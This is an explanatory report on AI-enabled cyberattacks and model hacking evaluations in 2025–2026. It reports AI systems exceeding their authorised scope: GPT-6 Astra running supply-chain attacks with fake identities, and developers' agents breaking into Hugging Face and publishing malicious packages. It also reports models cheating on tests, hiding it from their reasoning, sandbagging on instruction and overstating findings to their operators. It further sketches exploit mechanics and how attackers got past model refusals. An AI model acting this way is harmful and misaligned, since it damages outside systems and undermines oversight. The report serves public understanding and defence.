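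AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI replied that AISI had used a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Disabling the safeguards makes sense for measuring what a model can do, since an attacker might steal the model or get around its protections. But the results do not show what an ordinary customer could make it do.

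### The cyber time horizon

AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. Length here means the time a human expert would need, and the model itself might take more or less. For its shorter tasks, AISI estimates this time by timing people on more than a third of them and using experts' estimates for the rest. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so AISI calculates a model's "cyber time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. It would succeed at 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble AISI's tasks.

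In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the older rate and 94 minutes at the newer one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went well beyond both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. At the newer rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take nearly five doublings, or about 23 months, but Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5. This comparison exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at cyber tasks when it came out. AISI could not tell whether the two new models were the start of a faster trend or a one-off leap.

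AISI could not answer that question because its tests had become too easy. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the horizon of a model that solves nearly every task could be 12 hours or far longer. AISI allows models only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. Without this limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models easier to compare, but the results understate what they can do for an attacker willing to pay for more computing.

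With so few long tasks, one that happens to suit the models can noticeably change the estimate. The trend before Mythos Preview depends less on any single model, since leaving out one model at a time moves the doubling time only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a separate safety research firm, tested ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with an average of 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At the 50% success rate Lyptus used, the best models it tested could handle tasks that take an expert about three hours. Both groups found faster growth in recent years, but they used similar methods, so a flaw in those methods could have skewed both estimates.

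### Unknown flaws in real software

Testers built the systems used in the exercises and ranges described so far, but models have also found flaws in real software, such as Mythos Preview's discovery of errors in cryptographic libraries. OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to find zero-days in a widely used browser and an operating system. The company's experts supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. The model had the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it produced a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

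Astra used a zero-day to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded from its cyber tests that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules.

In another test, OpenAI gave models 22 targets based on the kinds of software it uses to contain its own systems. Astra broke 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws in the test were zero-days. OpenAI does not rely on this software as its main protection, so the result does not mean Astra could escape from OpenAI's systems.

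Irregular worked with OpenAI on an outside evaluation using current software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63% of the challenges Irregular had labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, so the labels were only a rough guide to difficulty. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest.

One of Astra's zero-days would let an attacker run commands on a server through a common database system. Another affected a browser, but Irregular had turned off the protection that normally isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary user's machine. A third let an app on an up-to-date phone alter or delete text messages that it should only have been able to read.

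Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI reported two in its own tests. The results may differ because the two companies used different targets, and because OpenAI's trials used many helper agents and ran for up to 41 hours. Until someone else repeats OpenAI's experiment, the evidence for successful attacks on the best-protected software remains weaker than the evidence that Astra can find zero-days.

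A working exploit is good evidence that a flaw exists. In the test with 22 targets, for example, a model had to retrieve a hidden text that it could reach only by breaking in. Irregular reproduced the database flaw in several versions of the software, including the newest. But neither company named the affected products, because users may not have patched them yet. The makers' fixes will be a more independent check. OpenAI said only that it found "multiple" zero-days in the browser and operating system, so readers cannot count the confirmed flaws.

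Tests on known flaws are less informative about zero-days. In ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, along with the patches, and has to write exploits. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI thinks recall from training may have inflated this result. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different one it remembered from training.

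OpenAI therefore made a new version of the test using only flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two zero-days during the test. In another test, which used privately written programs that Astra could not have memorised, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts and Sol solved 68.7%. Memorisation therefore cannot explain most of Astra's advantage.

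OpenAI has reasons both to exaggerate and to play down its models' abilities. A strong result can attract customers who do security work, but it also obliges the company to add expensive safeguards. Irregular's tests are a useful check, although Irregular ran them with OpenAI's cooperation. AISI's results on Zero Energy are stronger evidence because AISI is a government body and used its own range.

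### Attacks outside the rules

A model can also attack systems that the tester has told it to leave alone. In September 2026 AISI published the results of a simulated security test in which GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the test's scope. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means it reached its target by tampering with software the target uses. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The attacks took place only in the simulation, and AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, programs meant to detect and block such activity.

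Astra created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers of open-source software. It used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews in comments, and it added malicious code. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on other systems.

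These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that Astra respects security boundaries better than Sol. OpenAI based part of that claim on a simulation using more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may behave better on ordinary tasks but worse in a situation that tempts it to attack, like the one AISI tested. Hacking ability may also explain part of the gap between 29.2% and 6.3%, since a model needs it to complete such an attack. But AISI found that Astra also engaged in unauthorised activities more often, so ability is probably not the whole explanation.

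Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its test. A model that believes nothing is real might take more risks, or it might behave better because it suspects it is being watched. AISI thinks Astra might attempt similar attacks outside a simulation. In a separate AISI test earlier in the year, agents with internet access had already acted against real people and systems. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations only after adding live monitoring and tighter internet controls, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access.

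Cheating can also distort scores, because a model that looks up a solution online or attacks the software that marks its work may appear to have solved a task it cannot do. Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried it in some of AISI's cyber tests without being asked to. The Decoder reported attempts in 14.1% of runs by GPT-5.4, 12.6% by GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% by GPT-5.5, 9.1% by Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% by Mythos Preview. More capable models did not cheat more often.

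A setup error had made one test impossible to solve, and a model taking it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that asking models about their conduct did not reliably uncover cheating, and that models often left it out of their written reasoning.

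AISI has people read the records of the runs behind its published results and knows of no successful cheating in them. Cheating is therefore unlikely to account for much of the progress on its ranges, though reviewers could miss a clever shortcut. A model could also hide what it can do. Astra was able to underperform on tests without getting caught when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI did not report that Astra does this without instructions, but the finding makes a low score less reassuring than it used to be.

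### How far open-weight models lag behind

The highest scores in AISI's cyber tests have come from closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. These developers can monitor users, block requests and withdraw a model. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, making it open-weight, anyone can run a private copy and remove its safeguards. AISI therefore tracks how long open-weight models take to match the abilities of closed ones.

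In July 2026, leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The gap was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On the shorter tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the longer attacks in the ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. A model with the necessary hacking skills might also fail there because it cannot keep to a long plan.

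If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November 2026. An open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, would follow between January and April 2027. AISI warned that open-weight models may not keep up this pace, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model, partly on writing exploits for known flaws. AISI said Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

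Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help little if the model gets stuck at the same step each time. DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older. But on short tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

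## Real break-ins in which AI took part

People have used AI models to break into companies and government agencies since at least 2025. They have mostly relied on ordinary weaknesses, such as leaked passwords, rather than on new flaws like those GPT-6 Astra found in tests. In 2026, AI developers' own agents also attacked outside systems without authorisation. For many of these incidents, the only public evidence of what the AI did is a statement from a company or an official.

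### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, which the company called GTG-1002. The group broke into a handful of its targets, including government agencies, but Anthropic did not name them.

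Human operators chose each target. Their software divided each attack into small jobs, such as listing the programs on a server or testing a password, and gave them to copies of Claude. Each job looked like routine security work. The operators also claimed to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences.

After that, people stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. They decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen passwords on other machines, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting in, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the plan. In another, Claude took 2 to 6 hours to copy and sort a database of user accounts, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on it. People therefore contributed about 3% to 5% of the working time in these two examples.

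Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work across the campaign. It based this on the pattern and pace of the requests, which reached several per second, far faster than a person could type. But it did not explain how it compared a person's effort with a model's. The percentage is a poor measure of skill, because someone who leaves an ordinary scanning program running overnight also contributes very little of the working time. Better evidence of skill is that Claude sorted the stolen data by its value to spies and worked out which passwords opened which systems.

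Claude also misled its operators, often overstating what it had found and occasionally making up data. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over AISI's hardest simulated network in every attempt without a person checking its work, so the obstacle has probably shrunk.

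Several outside experts doubted Anthropic's account. The security researcher Dan Tentler told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others pointed out that most of the intrusions had failed and that the group relied on standard hacking tools, which defenders know how to detect. Anthropic's account also left out technical traces, such as the addresses of the group's servers, that other organisations could have looked for in their own records. The company corrected its first public summary, which gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second, to say that there were thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

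These objections cast more doubt on whether this was a new kind of attack than on whether it happened. Anthropic could read the group's requests to Claude, and few victims have such direct evidence that an attacker used AI. But outsiders had to trust the company about Claude's share of the work and the link to China.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. During that time it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it noticed the group.

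### Thefts from government bodies

Before GTG-1002's attacks, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, some of them government bodies, and threatened to publish the data unless they paid. Anthropic identified the case in June 2025. The criminal directed the work much more closely than GTG-1002 did.

In February 2026 Bloomberg reported a larger theft, from several Mexican agencies. The Israeli security company Gambit Security said that an unknown person had used Claude for about a month from December 2025 and had taken 150 gigabytes of data. The stolen data reportedly included voter records and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. The use of AI is well supported, because Gambit found the attacker's conversations with Claude, and Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved.

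The size of the theft is less certain. Mexico's electoral institute and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached their systems. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million records cannot each belong to a different living taxpayer. The total might include companies, dead people and duplicates, or it might be the number of records in the source database rather than the number the attacker copied.

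### Attack software that anyone can download

By the second half of 2026, attackers could get software like GTG-1002's without building it themselves. In July a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program meant for testing an organisation's own defences. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents pursue it with standard hacking tools. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate, along with a paid version.

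The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Attackers had used it since at least August against governments and nine other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). Some gained administrator rights less than three hours after choosing a target. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reported that they had combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents. South Korean police also arrested seven people over the theft of about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX.

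Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that ARTEX was reportedly behind a compromise at the European Commission.

ARTEX helps attackers exploit weaknesses that are already known. The NCSC observed on 24 November that none of the weaknesses in the recent wave of attacks were new, and that a typical attacker could already get the tools the agents used. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the agents look for default or leaked passwords, badly configured cloud systems and similar mistakes. They do well against poorly monitored systems, such as a supplier portal or an old service that an organisation forgot to switch off. The FBI warned that the traffic is noisy enough to set off alarms but that defenders may have too little time to respond.

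ARTEX has no model of its own, so each user connects it to one. The FBI examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled and found that these mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models. The attackers did not need the best models available, since the Flash models are cheap and capable and did not observably resist when users described an attack as a security test.

Some attackers do not pay for their models. Amazon runs decoy computers that record what intruders do, and between 3 October and 5 November these decoys captured records from ARTEX agents. In the most prominent campaign, the agents stole customers' access keys for AI models and used them to search for more keys at the customers' expense, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Stolen keys make it harder for an AI company to ban the attacker, because the requests come through an honest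 customer's account.

### The attack on Britain's benefits system

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Britain's state pensions and benefits, about £1.3 billion a day. It detected suspicious activity on the evening of Wednesday 25 November 2026, according to *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge* (Faisal, 2026), and took many of its online services down on Thursday. Some reports put the shutdown on Friday, but Thursday better fits *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026), which reported on Saturday that the department had taken systems offline over the previous couple of days.

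On Saturday the DWP confirmed a deliberate attack, describing it as "an attempt to gain unauthorised access to our systems". Neither this wording nor the outage, which the department itself caused as a precaution, shows whether the attackers got in. If they were as fast as the quickest ARTEX users, they could have gained administrator rights between the first alarm on Wednesday evening and the shutdown the next day.

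The shutdown stopped people from making new online claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, or reporting changes to existing claims. Faisal reports that the department brought in 600 extra staff to answer calls. It restored the Universal Credit platform, which serves 8.4 million people, on 2 December, but new claimants still had to prove their identity by phone or in person, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*. Regular payments continued throughout. The Department for Work and Pensions said in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* that it had no evidence of customer data loss, although it was still investigating.

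On Monday 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used AI tools. He cited "the speed and nature of the activity", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*. Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the pensions department, told MPs that the government believed the same. Associated Press (2026) reported that the authorities had not determined who was behind the attack.

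IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) points out that the government has not identified the AI tools and that its assessment is not a completed forensic finding. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, since the WannaCry worm reached computers around the world within a day in 2017 without any, and an ordinary script can try thousands of passwords an hour. The "nature" of the activity could be better evidence if, for example, investigators saw an intruder read one error message after another and immediately adjust its next attempt, on many systems at once. But the government has not described what they saw. Its conclusion is plausible because ARTEX and similar programs were already in wide use, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

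### How investigators know that an attacker used AI

The best evidence comes from the model's developer, which can read what the attacker asked for and what the model did. Anthropic had this evidence for GTG-1002. But a developer can see only how its own models are used, and nobody has such records when an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

Investigators can also examine an attacker's computers. That is how the FBI learned which models ARTEX users preferred and how Gambit found the conversations in the Mexican case. This evidence is almost as good, but it comes mostly from careless attackers. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. People who hide their control panels may prefer different models and targets.

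A victim usually has only its own records as evidence. These can show that a program rather than a person was sending the requests, but it is harder to tell whether a model was choosing them. Decoys help with this, and the NCSC advises organisations to place false passwords and files where no legitimate user would go. An agent that follows them reveals itself and wastes time, although a human intruder might do the same.

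None of this identifies who was responsible. Criminals and spies from different countries can all download ARTEX, so finding it on a network barely narrows the list of suspects. Amazon had only "moderate confidence" that the activity its decoys recorded came from groups linked to China.

### Counting AI-assisted attacks

Burnham also told MPs that November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the count to the NCSC, but neither it nor The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* gives a number. The claim would be true if there were 13 attacks in November after two a month from May to October, or more than 300 after 50 a month.

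The numbers behind Burnham's comparison may be small. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks of all kinds (about 153 a month), according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). It gave support in 337 cases (28 a month) and judged 80 of them nationally significant (fewer than seven a month). If Burnham meant only the cases that needed support, a handful of extra incidents could produce a dramatic comparison.

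A real increase is still likely. ARTEX did not exist in May or June, and the FBI dates its first known criminal use to August, so attackers were without it for about half of the six months. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September, which supports Burnham's general point but not his exact comparison.

Better recognition could explain part of the rise. The FBI published its alert in mid-November, and the NCSC followed with advice on recognising attacks by agents. A security team that read either one could label as "AI-assisted" an intrusion it would have called "automated" in the summer. The label can also cover both an attacker who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fake email and one whose agents do nearly all the work.

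The total also depends on whether investigators count campaigns, targets or successful intrusions. In October attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service from the software company ConnectWise and used ARTEX to target more than 2,250 organisations connected to those customers. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the attackers had gained access to all of these organisations, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) described only attempted sign-ins. iAfrica explains that Microsoft counted the attempts, while the security company Huntress confirmed at least 162 compromised organisations.

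| Campaign | Targets attempted | Confirmed intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | About 30 | A handful |
| Customers of ConnectWise users, 2026 | More than 2,250 | At least 162 |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | More than 200 | At least nine |

These three campaigns had nearly 2,500 targets, so the number of attacks depends on whether campaigns or targets are counted. Reported figures also differ for the last campaign, by a Chinese espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. iAfrica reported at least nine compromised organisations, but The Vanguard USA reported about 140 breached targets in 11 days. The higher figure may include organisations that the group only tried to enter. Until the NCSC publishes its number and its definition, Burnham's claim is better evidence of the trend's direction than of its size.

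### Developers' agents that acted without authorisation

In the cases described above, a person chose to attack someone. During 2026, however, several AI developers found that their own agents had acted against outside systems without authorisation. Some incidents involved the Australian Medicare portal in June, US government websites, and the company Hugging Face in July. In others, Anthropic's agents acted against three organisations and Google's Gemini acted against three companies.

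Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the attack and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, which held something that looked useful for the task.

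On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. One of them, Mythos 5, had published a malicious Python package in a public library that programmers use worldwide. The package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Their owners had no part in the test, and an attacker could have used the same access to steal data. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

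OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites for a way in during the summer, as the Associated Press reported in September. This does not imply that they found one. OpenAI disclosed the incidents only in late September, shortly before it paused training of its latest models.

Britain's AISI had the same problem in its own tests. In July researchers found 19 unsanctioned actions involving real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%), according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack on an open-source software project but failed. The researchers found no evidence of harm outside the test. These agents were taking cyber tests with internet access, so an agent that books travel or answers customers would probably misbehave far less often.

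### Late disclosure

A victim that learns of an intrusion quickly can change its passwords, look for altered files and remove any access the intruder left behind. Otherwise, that access may remain in place for months. Anthropic told the public about its models' first break-ins at least three months after the earliest tests, and OpenAI waited until September to disclose what its agents had done in the summer. Either company may have privately warned the affected organisations earlier, so the victims may have found out before the public did.

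Governments have reason to want early notice. A few odd requests to a public website may look harmless to the agency that runs it, but the developer may have records showing that the same agents tried dozens of other sites and what they were looking for. If the agency receives those records weeks later, it may already have deleted its own logs from that time and would have difficulty checking the developer's account.

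Anthropic handled GTG-1002 faster, but in that case it was exposing an outside attacker. A company that reports a break-in by its own agents risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it has more reason to delay. A company may also report late because it did not know about the attack sooner. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to recognise that its own agents were responsible.

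### People with models and agents without orders

Criminals and spies who use AI want the same things as before, mainly money and secrets. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make them faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Developers' agents were instead trying to finish a task, and an outside system seemed to offer a way to do it. This makes their targets harder to predict. A tax agency knows that criminals want its records, but the operator of an obscure government website has little reason to expect hundreds of agents to search it for a clue to a test question.

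The two kinds of attack also need different resources. ARTEX lets a person with little training run several attacks at once on a cheap model, and its users succeed because many organisations leave simple weaknesses unfixed. The attack on Hugging Face required hundreds of agents built on a leading developer's models. For now, few organisations can run so many agents of that quality, but open-weight models have been a few months behind the frontier on hacking tests, so that advantage may not last long.

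A government can arrest human suspects, as South Korea did with seven, and impose sanctions on another state's spies. Neither measure would deter an AI agent. But a developer whose agents misbehave can stop them, keeps detailed records and is usually based in a country where it can be taken to court. A government has none of these advantages when an anonymous ARTEX user runs an open-weight model.

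Attacks by people are the more immediate danger for governments, because they are already frequent and the attackers deliberately take data or disrupt services. The DWP attack, whatever part AI played in it, also showed that an attack can interrupt a service for millions of people even when no theft is confirmed, because a careful department will switch off its own systems.

Attacks by developers' agents have been rarer and have caused less known harm, but they pose a risk governments have little experience with. A defence ministry that finds hundreds of agents in its network would probably suspect a hostile state first. If the company running them took a week to recognise its own test, as OpenAI did, ministers might have to decide how to respond before anyone could tell them it was an accident.

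## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

AI models help both attackers and defenders find flaws. By the autumn of 2026, the models were finding flaws in widely used software faster than people could fix them. Frequently updated software will probably be safer after this period than before it. The danger is greater for old systems that are hard to update, which governments have many of, and for encrypted data that someone has already copied.

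### One discovery, two uses

In November 2026 the security firm Calif disclosed Java4Shell, a flaw in the software that runs Java programs on many servers. The flaw is in the code that decodes Base64, a common way of writing data as text. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that when the end of the input is short and badly formed, the code miscalculates a length and writes 64 bytes where it should write at most two, overwriting adjacent memory.

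Someone who knows this much can correct the calculation or try to exploit the error. Exploiting it took more work, because an attacker cannot choose the values of the 62 bytes. Calif used them to overwrite the recorded length of a nearby list. That let Calif write values of its choice elsewhere in memory, read secrets from the server and finally run its own commands.

Java's maintainers released a fix the same afternoon, but a fix protects only the machines that install it. Administrators had to replace Java everywhere it ran, including copies packed inside other applications. Even when defenders write a fix before attackers write an exploit, attackers can therefore break into machines that haven't installed the fix.

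### The defenders' advantages

A software company has the source code of its own products, the text that its programmers wrote. Outsiders often have only the finished program, which is harder to read. This advantage does not exist for open-source software such as Linux, because everyone has the code.

Defenders can also get the best models first. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, to search the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. The model flagged 2,308 suspected flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them at a cost of about $1.21 million, or about $700 per reproduced flaw, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). For 948 of the reproduced flaws, it wrote an exploit that would give someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote only 166 such exploits with the same research tool, according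 to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. A few months of exclusive access to a better model can give defenders a head start if they use the time to fix the flaws they find.

Models also write repairs. OpenAI's Codex Security tool scanned more than 30,000 collections of code between March and June 2026. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports 70,000 findings that human reviewers marked as fixed and more than 500,000 that software judged to be fixed. The smaller number is better evidence because a person checked each case. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

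Installing patches that quickly also has risks. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes an April 2026 Microsoft update that could make the servers managing a network's accounts restart repeatedly. An agency that had installed the update everywhere on the first day might have locked out its own staff.

Proofs give defenders an advantage that attackers cannot copy. Metz reports that Google researchers used AI to prove mathematically that the protocol of Signal, the messaging app, is secure. Such a proof can cover every possible message, whereas a test covers only the messages tried. However, a proof about a protocol does not rule out mistakes in the app or theft of an unlocked phone. It also usually assumes that the mathematical problems behind the encryption are hard to solve, and AI models are now making that less certain.

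### The attackers' advantages

Fixing most of a network's flaws can still leave it in danger, because an attacker may need only one that the defenders missed. Suppose a network has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. If the defenders fix 90, the attacker still has a 65% chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten. The defenders have to fix 99 to bring the chance down to 10%. Real break-ins take several steps, and defenders may notice the intruder at any of them, so the attacker's advantage is smaller than in this example.

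Patches also help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new code, and AI models can now do this for them. On 17 November Google reported finding software that studied new patches for popular website programs around the clock, wrote exploits and used them on sites that still ran the old version, without anyone approving the individual attacks. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that this work suits AI models because they have much less code to read than when they search for an unknown flaw.

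Some systems stay open to attack even when their owners are careful. A group with suspected links to China exploited a flaw in VMware vCenter, which manages virtual servers, for more than two months before a fix existed. SonicWall told customers to replace its sixth-generation firewalls immediately, so they had to buy new equipment rather than install an update. By contrast, Microsoft extended free updates for Windows 10 to October 2027, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

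### How a backlog grows

Faster repair shrinks the backlog of software flaws only if flaws are repaired faster than they are found. Suppose a group of software makers finds 120 flaws a month and repairs 80. After a year, 480 flaws would remain open, and clearing them would take another six months even if nobody found a new one. If AI doubled both rates, 960 would remain open after a year.

Programmes that use AI to look for flaws have similar backlogs. Anthropic has used Claude models to scan open-source software, and OpenAI does similar work through Patch the Planet, a project with the security company Trail of Bits.

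| Search | Findings reported or identified | Known fixes | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026, serious flaws only | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Anthropic, November 2026, all flaws | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet, earlier count | 858 | 143 | 17% |
| Patch the Planet, later count | 1,885 | 458 | 24% |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Linux, after ten days | 304 | 61 | 20% |

The two counts for Patch the Planet come from successive versions of OpenAI's *Daybreak* page. From the first version to the second, the number of issues without an accepted fix nearly doubled, from 715 to 1,427. But maintainers accepted 315 fixes in that time, equal to about 31% of the 1,027 new issues the project identified, which is a better rate than before. Some of the issues may be harmless, so the real backlog is probably smaller.

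Linux may be doing better. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote on 8 November that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*). Unlike most open-source projects, Linux has many paid developers.

### How quickly attackers and defenders move

Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Attackers used only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year, according to Google data in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). At that rate, they would use about one of the 480 flaws in the example above, but nobody knows in advance which one.

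Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 11 to 18. But Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 had not grown from the year before. The two companies covered different periods and keep separate records, so both could be right. Neither count shows exploited flaws doubling, as disclosures did.

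The attacks that do happen can come quickly. An AI agent found a flaw in remote-support software from BeyondTrust, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week. Defenders had found the flaw first, but customers who took more than a few days to install the fix were exposed to attackers who might never have found the flaw themselves.

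Repairs usually take longer than that. Maintainers need two weeks on average to write a patch for a serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and users then have to install it. In Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, organisations took a median of 32 days to fully fix exploited flaws in firewalls and similar equipment, and fixed only about 54% of them during the year.

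US federal agencies have strict deadlines for patching the most urgent flaws. In November attackers were exploiting a flaw in some versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, that let them log in to certain accounts with any password that was long enough. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that CISA gave agencies three days to patch it. Such deadlines direct agencies to the flaws that matter most. Of the roughly 95,000 flaws that researchers had reported by mid-November, CISA had added only about 200 to its list of exploited flaws. The deadlines do not show how fast agencies comply.

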